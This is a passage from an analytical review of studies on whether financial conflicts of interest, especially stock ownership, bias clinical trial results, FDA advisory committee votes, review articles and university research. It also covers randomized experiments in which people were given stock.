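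The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Most of the cardiovascular trials probably began before 2005, when journals started to require registration. Without that requirement, any investigator, with or without financial ties, could more easily abandon a failed trial or change its outcome. Yet Friedman and Richter found an association in papers from 2001, in two of the same journals. Their result and the cardiovascular one both fit a true odds ratio between about 1.1 and 1.5, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. An association that weak would also fit the hand surgery trials, but not the estimate from Ahn and colleagues, whose interval starts at 1.7.

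The field may matter because a financial tie can influence a result only if the company can gain from that result. Ahn and colleagues included only trials of drugs whose manufacturers they could identify, and they counted only ties to the manufacturer of the drug being tested. Many hand surgery trials probably compare two ways of operating or splinting, with no product that a shareholder could profit from. Joint replacement depends heavily on technology that companies sell, and the association was strong in that field. This explanation fits the surgical studies well, but it fits the cardiovascular trials less well because that field has many profitable drugs and devices.

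### Pooled ties

All these studies except Okike and colleagues' pooled different kinds of financial tie in their main result, which can hide a strong association with one kind. Suppose that 100 trials have a tie, that 15 of them involve stock and have favourable results 75% of the time, and that the other 85 have favourable results 40% of the time, the same as trials without ties. The pooled rate is then about 45%, for an odds ratio of only 1.2. A study of 550 trials would usually miss a difference that small. The overall result for cardiovascular trials therefore does not rule out an association with stock, and the rougher comparison by type of tie is better evidence against one.

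A later study that Friedman worked on illustrates how much the kind of financial tie can matter. It examined whether public health researchers reported that an exposure was harmful. According to Lab Manager's *Public Health Researchers Paid by Industry or Military*, about 20% of the 64 studies whose authors had a financial conflict found no risk, compared with 13.5% of studies without one. Employment by an organisation predicted such findings, while research funding from it did little to predict them. Combining grants and salaries in one category would have obscured this difference.

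Pooling can also make stock look more important than it is, if readers assume that an association with "financial ties" applies to shares. The figures from Ahn and colleagues allow a rough check. Their 41 stockholders were lead investigators on at most 41 of the 132 trials with ties. Suppose that all 41 trials had been positive and that the other 91 had been positive as often as trials without ties (52%). Then about 89 of the 132 (67%) would have been positive, but 103 (78%) were. Unless many of the unspecified ties were stock, stock on its own is unlikely to account for the association.

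In that sample, consulting fees, employment or other ties were probably associated with favourable results too. But in the 509 trials, only stock was clearly associated with them after adjustment. The two odds ratios are almost identical, at 3.57 for any tie and about 3.5 for stock, but they measure different things, so neither study replicates the other.

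## Votes and reviews by experts with financial interests

Unlike researchers who run a trial, experts who judge finished research have no influence over its design or data. Members of an expert committee also vote on the same product after seeing the same evidence. If members with a stake in a drug vote for it more often than their colleagues at the same meeting, the drug's quality can't explain the difference. Most research on such votes concerns the FDA's advisory committees. It has found weak and inconsistent links between financial ties and votes, except for a strong link among members who sat on an advisory board of the company whose product was under review. The results rarely separate stock ownership from other financial ties.

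### The interests that committee members may hold

An FDA advisory committee has about ten standing members, mostly academics and doctors, and temporary members join them for particular meetings. The committee votes on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA makes its own decision afterward. Members declare their financial interests before each meeting. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict or grant a waiver that lets them vote.

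FDA rules keep the largest shareholders from voting on advisory committees. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rules at the time automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. In 2008 the FDA lowered the limit to $50,000 for all of a member's conflicting interests combined. Even before then, most holdings were modest. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) lists 49 investments that members declared in companies whose products were under review, at least 45 of them worth $50,000 or less.

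A $50,000 holding usually gains or loses little from a committee's vote. In *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, a study funded by the FDA, Golec and Vernon (2009) measured how far share prices departed from their expected course around meetings in 2006. Around meetings on general topics, the affected companies' shares fell an average of 0.09% below that course over three days, or $45 on a $50,000 holding. Meetings on particular products mostly had weak effects too. But these are averages, and they capture only what investors had not already expected. Someone with $50,000 of Genentech stock would have lost about $12,000 when the shares fell after the 1987 vote on t-PA.

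### Votes at the same meeting

Peter Lurie and his colleagues worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure of members' interests. They examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting member declared a financial conflict. They could analyse votes at only 76 of the meetings, because the others concerned general topics or had no suitable yes-or-no question about a product.

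For each meeting, Lurie and colleagues divided the proportion of members with a financial tie who voted for the drug by the proportion of other members who did. If three of four members with a tie and five of ten others voted for it, the ratio was 1.5. They combined the ratios from all meetings that had both kinds of member and a split vote. The FDA later paid Ackerley and colleagues to extend the analysis to March 2008 and to committees on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines.

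| Members' tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| To the product's sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39), 11 meetings | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10), 39 meetings |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28), 18 meetings | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29), 57 meetings |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17), 23 meetings | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21), 71 meetings |

Members with a tie to the sponsor were, if anything, less likely to vote for its product, although chance could explain the difference. Members with a tie to a competitor were somewhat more likely to vote for the product, even though such a vote would normally hurt that competitor. The FDA took this as evidence that financial interests do not bias votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may reflect sympathy with the industry as a whole. They also pointed out that the FDA may screen out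 people with ties to the sponsor more strictly, which would leave only those with the weakest ties to vote.

The association with competitor ties is less certain than the earlier study suggested. The later study covered more meetings, which should have narrowed the confidence interval, but its interval is about twice as wide. This suggests that the earlier interval was too narrow. Both studies also included a simulation in which members with ties voted for a product at the same rate as their colleagues at that meeting. In the larger sample, members with competitor ties cast 95 favourable votes, compared with an expected 82.5 (interval 72.1 to 92.9). The simulation also overstates the certainty, because it treats the colleagues' rate as exact even though that rate often comes from only a few people.

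Neither study includes separate results for stock. Investments made up 26% of the interests in the larger sample, and consulting made up 42%. The researchers knew the value of most of these interests but did not compare investors' votes with consultants'.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

A member may have ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, and the two studies counted such people in both categories. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, counted them separately. The data covered 1,379 members of drug committees, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Each row below makes a comparison with members who had no financial ties, and the intervals are approximations calculated from the p-values.

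| Members' tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tie, to the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Any tie, to the sponsor and a competitor | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor. The chance was 63% for those with a tie only to the sponsor and 84% for those who served on the sponsor's advisory board but not on a competitor's.

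It makes sense that an exclusive tie would matter more. If approval of a drug raises its maker's shares by 5% and lowers a rival's by 3%, a member with $20,000 in the maker gains $1,000, but one who also has $20,000 in the rival gains only $400. Similarly, a consultant with five clients can risk annoying one of them. But Pham-Kanter's figures are only weak evidence for this. The estimates of 1.49 and 1.16 are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance, even though one is statistically significant and the other isn't.

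The result for advisory boards is much stronger, but its cause is unclear. A board member may have helped plan the drug's trials and may feel loyal to the people who ran them. Companies also invite experts who already think well of their products, and those experts would have voted for the drug without payment.

Pham-Kanter's abstract gives no estimate for ownership, although about a quarter of the interests included an ownership stake, according to The Incidental Economist. About a third involved consulting, and 14% involved a seat on an advisory board or steering committee. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports a panel discussion in which the researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, said that support rose from 50% to 85% if a member advised the sponsor or had "some kind of financial or ownership stake". The 85% combines the two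 kinds of tie and is nearly the same as the published figure for advisory boards alone, so it can't be used as an estimate for shareholders.

The published figures do suggest that ties other than board seats had a smaller average effect. If board members made up 14% of those with an exclusive tie to the sponsor, the remaining members would need to have voted for it about 60% of the time to produce the overall 63%:

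0.14 × 84% + 0.86 × 60% ≈ 63%

Shareholders could have been well above or below that 60%.

### Expertise and votes for approval

Experts with company ties may also know more about the drugs. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared members' votes with the FDA's eventual decisions. When the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. That alone is weak evidence of better judgement, because a member who voted for every drug would never have opposed one that the FDA approved. Golec and Cooper also report that conflicts were, if anything, associated with slightly fewer votes for approval, which counts against simple leniency. But the FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, so agreement may partly reflect whose advice it followed. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer on its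 board.

In a later paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that whether committee members with conflicts favored approval depended on how a conflict was defined. These members were slightly more likely to vote for approval on the FDA's narrow measure, but significantly less likely to on a broader one. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that members' expertise affected their votes. After Congress passed a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. If financial ties had been a major source of votes for approval, removing them should have reduced those votes, unless the drugs under review had also improved.

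### Decisions that would have changed

Lurie and colleagues recounted each vote without the members who had conflicts of interest. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, mostly because removing members from a unanimous vote for the drug always shrinks the margin. Without three of its members, for example, a 12 to 0 vote becomes 9 to 0. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes and removed only members with ties to the sponsor, the margin became less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

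Removing everyone with a conflict of interest would not have changed any decision in the first study. In the larger sample, doing so would have changed the outcome at seven of 139 meetings. Six of the seven changes would have created or broken a tied vote, and they would have gone in both directions. The only reversal concerned FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine. In May 2007 a committee voted 9 to 6 that its benefits exceeded its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. Removing the members with financial ties to competitors would have reversed that vote, but removing those with ties to the sponsor would not have reversed any vote.

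Two meetings outside these samples had more striking results. In 2005 a committee considered whether three painkillers (COX-2 inhibitors) were too dangerous to stay on the market. Lurie and colleagues cite an analysis in which 93% of the votes by members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes by members without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. At a later review of three cancer immunotherapies, reported in Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*, members with waivers voted to keep the drugs' disputed uses more than three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds of the time for other members. One of the six outcomes would have been different without the members who had waivers.

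Reporters probably examined these meetings because the votes were controversial, so the meetings are poor evidence of what usually happens. They show that financial ties can coincide with the deciding votes when a committee is closely split. The COX-2 figures concern consulting fees, and the cancer figures do not separate stock from other interests. Recounts that exclude members with financial ties also assume that the remaining members would have voted the same way without hearing those colleagues' arguments.

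Recent votes may be scarce. Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) quotes a researcher as saying the current US administration had cancelled nearly all of the committees' meetings.

### Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks

A review article's author has more freedom than a committee member, because the author chooses which studies to include and how to describe them. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. The study also looked for any ties between the reviews' authors and the food and drink industry, including undisclosed ones.

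The paper misprints its main result. Its abstract says that conclusions were favourable to the drinks in 18 of 22 reviews by authors with conflicts and 4 of 9 by authors without, a risk ratio of 7.36. Those counts would give a ratio of only 1.84. The paper's table of results has 1 of 9 instead, and this must be the correct figure, because it produces the printed ratio and fits the total of 19 favourable reviews:

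(18 ÷ 22) ÷ (1 ÷ 9) = 7.36

The confidence interval is very wide (1.15 to 47.22). The paper's tables also make it possible to separate authors' ties from the reviews' funding:

| Authors' ties and funding | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ties, with sweetener industry funding | 4 | 0 |
| Ties, with funding from competitors | 0 | 4 |
| Ties, no declared industry funding | 14 | 0 |
| No ties, no declared industry funding | 1 | 8 |

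Makers of sugar and bottled water, which compete with artificially sweetened drinks, funded all four of the unfavourable reviews by authors with ties. When a company or trade group paid for a review, its conclusion always suited the funder. Among reviews with no declared sponsorship (the last two rows), conclusions were favourable in all 14 by authors with ties and in only one of the nine by authors without ties.

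Five reviews reached favourable conclusions despite unfavourable results. All five had authors with financial ties but no industry sponsor, so sponsorship does not explain the mismatch in these reviews. All eight reviews with unfavourable results by authors without such ties reached unfavourable conclusions.

The coding makes these results less convincing than they appear from the counts. Mandrioli and colleagues classed a conclusion as favourable even if it only called the evidence inconclusive, but classed mixed results as unfavourable. An honest author who called mixed results inconclusive would therefore seem to have contradicted the evidence.

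In 12 of the 14 reviews with ties and no declared industry funding, the authors had not disclosed the tie, and the researchers had to find it in CVs, other articles, databases or Google results. The researchers do not mention hiding the reviews' conclusions from the people who searched for ties, who could have searched harder after reading a favourable review. Some ties may also have begun after the review came out, perhaps because a company liked it. Eight of the 14 reviews named no funder, so industry may have paid for some of them.

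Stock cannot be separated from other ties here either. It was counted together with grants, lecture fees, travel, past employment and many other ties, which could be to any part of the food industry. An author with shares in a sugar company would have counted the same as one with shares in a sweetener company, although the two would want opposite conclusions.

### Guidelines, opinion pieces and public testimony

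A 2020 Cochrane review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues combined 21 studies of financial conflicts in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Across all four, documents with conflicts made favourable recommendations 1.26 times as often as those without (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The ratio was 1.26 for guidelines, 1.20 for committee reports, 1.20 for narrative reviews and 2.62 for opinion pieces, but none was statistically significant alone. A larger association in opinion pieces would be plausible because they leave authors the most freedom, but that estimate was imprecise (0.91 to 7.55). Most of the studies compared documents that might also have differed in other ways, such as the drug discussed. The estimates also combine all types of financial ties, so they don't isolate the association with equity ownership.

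Votes on a single guideline avoid that problem but involve very few people. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* reports how 26 experts voted on a Japanese guideline for gout and high uric acid. On one question about drug treatment, 17 of the 18 without financial conflicts and seven of the eight with them supported it. On another, two of the 18 supported treatment and none of the eight did. These votes show no sign of bias towards drugs, but eight people are too few to rule it out.

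A more recent review of FDA committees alone, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, covers 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, but members of the public who spoke at the meetings consistently had higher odds of giving favourable testimony if they had financial conflicts, by a factor of 3.0 to 6.1. These speakers' conflicts included consulting fees and research funding as well as stock.

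Companies help choose these speakers, which could account for much of that association. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting, and 32 testimonies from patient groups that had received money from a company with an interest in the outcome. A patient who is grateful for a drug may support it sincerely, and a company has reason to pay for that patient's flight rather than a critic's.

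Some patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees have ties to industry-funded organizations. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) measures how common these ties are but does not test whether they affect votes. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' ties than to those of the committees' scientific members.

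## Universities that own shares in the companies they study

A researcher who owns no shares may work for a university that does. Surveys show that universities commonly hold such stakes, often in start-ups built on professors' inventions. Nobody appears to have tested whether these stakes change research findings, so the case for bias depends on a few scandals. The clearest failures in those scandals concern money, patient consent and oversight, and nobody has shown that a university's shares distorted a scientific conclusion in any of them.

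### How common and how large the stakes are

*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* estimates that roughly two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored their research. The estimate comes from a 1999 survey by the Association of University Technology Managers, whose members license universities' inventions. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, the respondents were 139 US universities, 29 US hospitals and research institutes, 20 Canadian institutions and one patent management firm. They included 94 of the top 100 US research universities, so the figure describes institutions with many inventions to license, not colleges in general.

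The two-thirds figure is also a share of institutions, not studies, so a university with one small stake in one sponsor counts the same as a university with fifty stakes. The institutions in the survey formed just over 340 new companies in 1999, or about two each, which suggests that only a small part of any university's research involved a company it partly owned.

In its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, questioned 155 institutions that took equity in start-ups. About a quarter had started doing so before 1990, and nearly half started during the 1990s. Three quarters had no limit on how much of a company they could own, but most stakes were modest. Of the 121 institutions that reported their average holding, 85% put it at 10% or less and only 6% put it above 20%. More recently, TechNewsLit reported that nearly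 500 of the 1,024 companies formed in 2016 to commercialise American institutions' research gave those institutions equity.

*Equity and the technology transfer strategies of American research universities* documents the earlier part of this rise and explains that equity appeals to universities because it can bring in revenue and aligns their interests with those of industry and faculty. That alignment helps to get a drug to market, but it is a problem if the university must also judge whether the drug works.

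British figures are more precise, because companies in the UK have to publish who owns them. *How does Equity Allocation in University Spinouts affect Fundraising Success* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2023) examined 650 spinouts (companies set up to commercialise university research) in which a university owned at least 1%. Among these, the average university stake was 31%. It fell from 33% in 2010 to 24% by 2020.

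Policy changes at leading universities contributed to the fall. *The Burden of University Stakes for Spin-Outs* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2025) shows that the average stake at Imperial College London dropped from 40% to 19% after June 2017, when the college began to let academics keep up to 95% of the founding equity. Cambridge and Oxford reduced their stakes in 2019.

Hellmann and colleagues measured how a company's founding shares were split between the university and the founders, excluding shares that investors bought. If investors later own 60% of the company, a university's founding stake of 31% shrinks to about 12% (31% × 0.4). The American averages may include companies at that later stage, so British universities do not necessarily own three times as much of their start-ups as American ones.

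### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare findings from universities that have a stake in a product with findings from universities that don't, so the claim that institutional equity biases research has not been tested directly.

*Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 publications about conflicts of interest at hospitals, medical schools and other institutions that treat patients. Forty-five named bias or distortion of research as a possible consequence, and half discussed institutions' income from patents, equity or similar property. But few of the empirical publications did more than describe cases, and the reviewers call for surveys and systematic analyses of business data to find out how much such interests bias research. They searched two medical databases and Google Scholar in July 2024,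 so they could have missed studies in economics or studies published since.

If stakes distort research, stricter conflict-of-interest policies might change what universities publish. In *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals*, Fabbri, Hone and colleagues (2021) looked for studies of such effects. They found 22 studies of the policies, but none measured any effect on research.

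The nearest thing to a comparison that Haarmann and colleagues cite is a finding that authors who worked in breast-cancer screening were less likely than other authors to acknowledge that it leads to unnecessary diagnoses and treatment. Their institutions had an interest because they provided the service, not because they owned shares, and the authors may have chosen to work in screening because they already believed in it. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that authors' own stock was associated with favourable trial results, but that finding can't be applied to stock held by their employers.

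A simple comparison between universities would also be subject to reverse causation if, as Hellmann and colleagues argue, universities insist on larger stakes in the companies they consider most promising. Their data support this only weakly. Of the spinouts in which the university's stake was above the median, 46% raised venture capital, compared with 39% of the rest, and the correlation between stake size and fundraising was close to zero.

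Large trials offer a way around this problem, because many hospitals often test the same drug under the same protocol and sponsor. Researchers could compare results at a university that owns part of the company with results at the other sites, especially for outcomes that need a doctor's judgement. A single site usually has too few patients for an informative comparison, so researchers would need data from many trials.

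Imperial's change of policy seems to offer another test, since it cut the university's stakes for reasons unrelated to any one company's prospects. Researchers could check whether papers about its spinouts became less favourable after 2017. But the academic founders' shares grew as the university's shrank. If the papers stayed equally favourable, it might be because neither kind of ownership matters, or because the founders' larger holdings had replaced the university's as a source of bias.

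### Boston University and Seragen

In 1987 Boston University paid about $25 million for 68.3% of Seragen, a cancer-drug company in Hopkinton, Massachusetts, according to The Harvard Crimson. This was far larger than an ordinary licensing stake. Two months later, ten of the university's trustees bought 10,325 Seragen shares, about 0.4% of the company. The trustees were ultimately responsible for the university's investments, so these ten had a small personal interest in whether it kept supporting Seragen.

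The university kept supporting Seragen. *BU writes off $16m of Seragen stake* (Gosselin, 1989) reported that the university was still spending between $800,000 and $1 million a month on the company's operating costs while it wrote off most of its original investment. In the mid-1990s it guaranteed $11.8 million of Seragen's bank loans. BioWorld reported that in return the university received warrants to buy 1.39 million shares at $4.75 each when the market price was $6.25. On paper the warrants were immediately worth about $2.1 million (1.39 million × $1.50), and would be worth much more if Seragen's drug succeeded.

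Boston University then took on part of the research. Under Seragen's *Service Agreement* (1997), it agreed to help the company with product research, clinical trials and quality control. Later that year it bought Seragen's manufacturing and trial-administration operations. *BU launches Marathon Biopharmaceuticals* (1998), in the university's newspaper BU Bridge, describes the resulting new firm, which had about 100 former Seragen employees. The university had invested in Seragen, guaranteed its debts and helped to run its trials.

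Under a 1998 deal, Ligand Pharmaceuticals would pay $30 million for Seragen at closing and another $37 million only if the FDA cleared Ontak, Seragen's lymphoma drug, within two years, Osborne reported in BioWorld. More than half of the price therefore depended on whether the FDA found the drug's trials convincing. Ligand made most of the conditional payments on Seragen and Marathon in August 1999, according to BioCentury's *Ligand deal* (1999).

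None of these reports and contracts describes a biased result, although the case had nearly every condition that could bias a trial. Boston University was not the only party with influence. According to BioWorld, the drug company Eli Lilly paid for the lymphoma trials, and the FDA reviewed the data before it cleared the drug. Seragen stopped a psoriasis trial while the university was its majority shareholder, even though an earlier study had looked encouraging. If the university could have gotten any result it wanted, it would presumably have kept that trial going. The documented damage was to the university's finances, because it had invested far too much in one company.

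### The University of Pennsylvania and Genovo

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) gave him an experimental gene therapy. Haarmann and colleagues report that Penn, the drug maker Biogen and James Wilson, the treatment's inventor, jointly owned a company called Genovo. Genovo funded a new institute at Penn, and the institute financed the trial. Wilson was a professor at Penn, a consultant to Genovo and an investigator on the trial.

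According to Haarmann and colleagues, nobody disclosed these interests when participants gave consent. Gelsinger's family sued, alleging that he had not received adequate information about the risks or the financial interests.

The trial also had scientific failures. The FDA found that the investigators had treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. In 2005 Penn paid about $517,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle federal allegations that included misrepresenting the trial's clinical findings to regulators.

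If those allegations were correct, the reports made the treatment look safer than it was, which is closer to a biased finding than anything known about Seragen. But that wouldn't show that Penn's shares were the cause. Wilson had his own stake, and when another company bought Genovo in 2000, he reportedly received stock worth about $13.5 million, while Penn received about $1.4 million. He had also spent years developing the therapy. An investigator with that much money and professional pride at stake might have played down side effects even if his university had owned no shares.

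Penn's stake more directly concerns the people who were supposed to supervise the trial. A university that owns part of a company has a reason not to ask hard questions about the company's founder. It is unknown whether that reason affected anyone at Penn.

### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

In September 2018 Charles Ornstein of ProPublica and Katie Thomas of The New York Times reported on Paige.AI, a start-up developing software to detect cancer in images of tissue. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, owned part of the company, as did the chairman of its pathology department, the head of one of its laboratories and a member of its board's executive committee. Paige.AI had exclusive rights to use the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides.

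The hospital's pathologists objected that a company founded by a few insiders would profit from slides that the whole department had spent decades collecting and interpreting. Oversight was also a problem because the department's chairman had a personal stake in the company using its work. The complaints were about who controlled the archive and who would profit from it, and the reporters did not show that anyone had exaggerated how well the software worked. In 2021 the FDA authorised the company's program for detecting prostate cancer.

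An exclusive licence could still make a biased result harder to catch. If a hospital tests software on its own slides and licenses those slides to only one company, a competitor can't repeat the test on them.

### How a stake could reach researchers who own nothing

Most people who work on a trial have no claim on their university's shares. The shares can affect the findings only through the decisions of people who know about them. The definition of institutional conflict that Haarmann and colleagues use requires the researcher to know about the institution's interest. That seems too narrow, because a dean who knows about a stake can steer money and staff towards a project without telling the scientists why.

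The institutional conflict policy of Washington University in St. Louis (2009), last revised in 2024, has safeguards that correspond to these routes. One route is ethics review. A university's ethics committee may include many of its employees, and if they demand stronger warnings or a smaller trial, they may delay a product that their employer partly owns. The policy allows the university to send a trial of such a product to an outside ethics committee and to have outsiders monitor how investigators assess its outcomes.

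The policy also covers officials who have the final say over both academic careers (appointments, salaries and promotions) and research resources such as laboratory space. If one of them has a conflict of interest, the university can remove that person from decisions about the investigator's pay, promotion and space. It can also name a senior colleague without a conflict as a "safe haven" to whom the investigator can take concerns.

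According to Haarmann and colleagues, Nancy Olivieri lost her position at the University of Toronto after she tried to warn about serious risks in a drug trial. The drug's maker, Apotex, had been supporting the university's new medical centre. Olivieri herself had nothing to gain from Apotex's money. Toronto's interest was a donation, not equity, and the timing alone does not prove that the donation was why she lost her position.

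University leaders and trustees may also hold shares personally. Haarmann and colleagues cite a 2013 study, which found that professors and senior academic officials received large fees and stock for serving as directors of healthcare companies. The Boston Globe (2021) examined stakes in start-ups held by trustees of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. A trustee who owns shares in a start-up has a personal financial incentive as well as institutional authority.

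At a meeting summarised in Harvard Law School's *Institutional Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Universities* (2013), Jonathan Cole, a former provost of Columbia University, said that high-profile faculty members often expect large equity shares and exceptions to conflict-of-interest policies. A university that owns part of a faculty member's company has more reason to grant those exceptions.

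These routes are plausible, but a safeguard's existence doesn't show how often it is needed. Safeguards can also have gaps. At Washington University, the conflict committee reviews the university's own holdings only when the research involves human participants, so it would not review a stake connected to a laboratory or animal study. The chancellor has final authority over how the university manages conflicts but is also one of the officials whose interests the policy covers.

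*Managing institutional conflicts* (McCoy, Ward and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 study in which only 28% of the leading American research institutions had a publicly available policy on institutional conflicts of interest, and 15% had a committee for them.

### Diffuse benefits and separate investment offices

There are also good reasons to expect institutional stakes to matter less than personal ones. Suppose a start-up is worth $40 million and a successful trial triples its value. A professor who owned 5% of the company would be $4 million richer. If a university that spends $2 billion a year owned the same 5%, its gain would be 0.2% of one year's budget, and the nurses and statisticians on the trial would get none of it.

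This argument is weaker when the stake is large compared with the institution's budget, as it was at Boston University. It is also weaker for departments that get their own share of licensing income and for staff whose job is to make such deals succeed.

Concern for its reputation may also protect a university against bias, since a scandal can hurt it more than the shares are worth, but the same concern can lead it to ignore a problem. Haarmann and colleagues describe a case that didn't involve shares, in which the University of Pittsburgh found no serious fault with the researcher Stephen Breuning after a few meetings and without examining his work there. Three years later, the government agency that had funded the research concluded that he had engaged in serious scientific misconduct.

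Many universities keep their investments separate from their research. Endowment managers don't normally consult the university's cardiologists before buying stock in a drug company, and cardiologists who don't know about the stock can't be trying to raise its price. For this reason, Washington University's conflict policy excludes shares managed by its investment company. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Academic Research* (Resnik, 2019) recommends policies that protect a university's decisions from inappropriate influence.

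Separation works less well when a university takes equity in return for a licence. The inventor usually knows about the deal, and colleagues who later test the invention may know too. The technology transfer office, which negotiates the deal, exists to bring the university's research to market.

McCoy and colleagues interviewed 25 administrators who handled conflicts of interest at major American research institutions. Many described a basic tension with technology transfer offices, although many also said the two sides worked together productively. One said the conflict office used to learn of the university's interest only after a clinical trial was booked and its investigator assigned, which was too late to change the research easily. The administrators volunteered for interviews and stood to benefit from a larger role for their offices, so their complaints may not be typical. Still, keeping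 business deals away from researchers can also hide those deals from the people who are supposed to check for conflicts. Some institutions avoid this by requiring the conflict committee to approve a deal before the university licenses its technology to a start-up.

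## Experiments that gave people stock at random

Researchers, committee members and universities mostly choose which shares they hold, so reverse causation could explain some of the association between their shares and their conclusions. Random assignment removes this problem because the people who get stock will on average resemble those who don't, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from having the stock. Several experiments have used this method, mostly with members of the public and small stakes. Stock changed how people reacted to news and how they voted, but there is little sign that it made them more favourable to the companies they owned.

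### How owners react to news

In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) tested whether owning something changes how people interpret news about it. Hirshman's doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on Financial Decision-Making* (2020), describes a nearly final version of the study in detail.

Online participants spent 2,000 points on shares in any three of six imaginary goods, each starting at 100 points a share. In each of 15 rounds, the price of each good either rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising, which participants had to estimate every round, whether or not they owned the good. They could earn $1 for an accurate estimate, and more if their own goods did well. Nothing distinguished the goods at the start, so participants' choices were effectively random. The pattern was the same when the researchers assigned the goods.

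Suppose that a good's price has risen in five of the first ten rounds. Hirshman's data suggest that people began the task roughly as if they had already seen 2.62 rises and 2.62 falls. Someone who starts there and applies the rules of probability correctly will put the chance of a rise at

(2.62 + 5) ÷ (5.24 + 10) = 50%

If the price then rises in round 11, the correct estimate becomes

(2.62 + 6) ÷ (5.24 + 11) = 53.1%

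If the price falls instead, the correct estimate is 46.9%. Participants' estimates were nearly correct for goods they did not own, rising by about 3.0 points for a 6% rise in price. For goods they owned, their estimates rose by about 3.6 points, a fifth more. In the example, an owner's estimate would be roughly 53.7% after a rise and 46.3% after a fall.

Owners therefore overreacted in both directions rather than becoming uniformly optimistic. Hirshman also compared goods with the same overall return. Estimates for owned goods were about 1.2 points higher than for other goods if the price had just risen, and about 2.3 points lower if it had just fallen. Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain this, because people who wanted to believe in their own goods would have played down the bad news.

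Hartzmark and colleagues instead attribute the overreaction to attention. In one version of the task, 176 participants also had to spot which of the six prices had turned green, and their answers were 11% more accurate when they picked a good they owned. In another version, participants gave estimates only for goods they did not own, and they overreacted to news about those goods too. If attention is the cause, shares might add little to the bias of an investigator who has spent five years on a drug and already watches every result closely.

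Allowing participants to trade made the results misleading. The remaining owners seemed to react more strongly to good news than to bad, as wishful thinking would predict, but some of those who had reacted most strongly to the bad news had sold and no longer counted as owners. When Hirshman counted these recent sellers as owners, reactions to good and bad news were about equally strong. Studies of trials could be misleading in the same way if investigators who lose faith in a drug sell their shares before the paper comes out.

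Hirshman left out 269 of the 840 participants because their estimates did not clearly follow the prices, so the results apply only to people who understood the task. In a second experiment in the dissertation, owners again reacted more to news than non-owners, but participants in general reacted too little. Whether owners react too much may therefore depend on the task.

A shareholder who overreacted in this way would be too confident in a drug after a good early result and too pessimistic after a bad one. This could produce the surplus of favourable results seen in shareholders' trials only indirectly, if shareholders tend to drop projects that start badly and continue those that start well.

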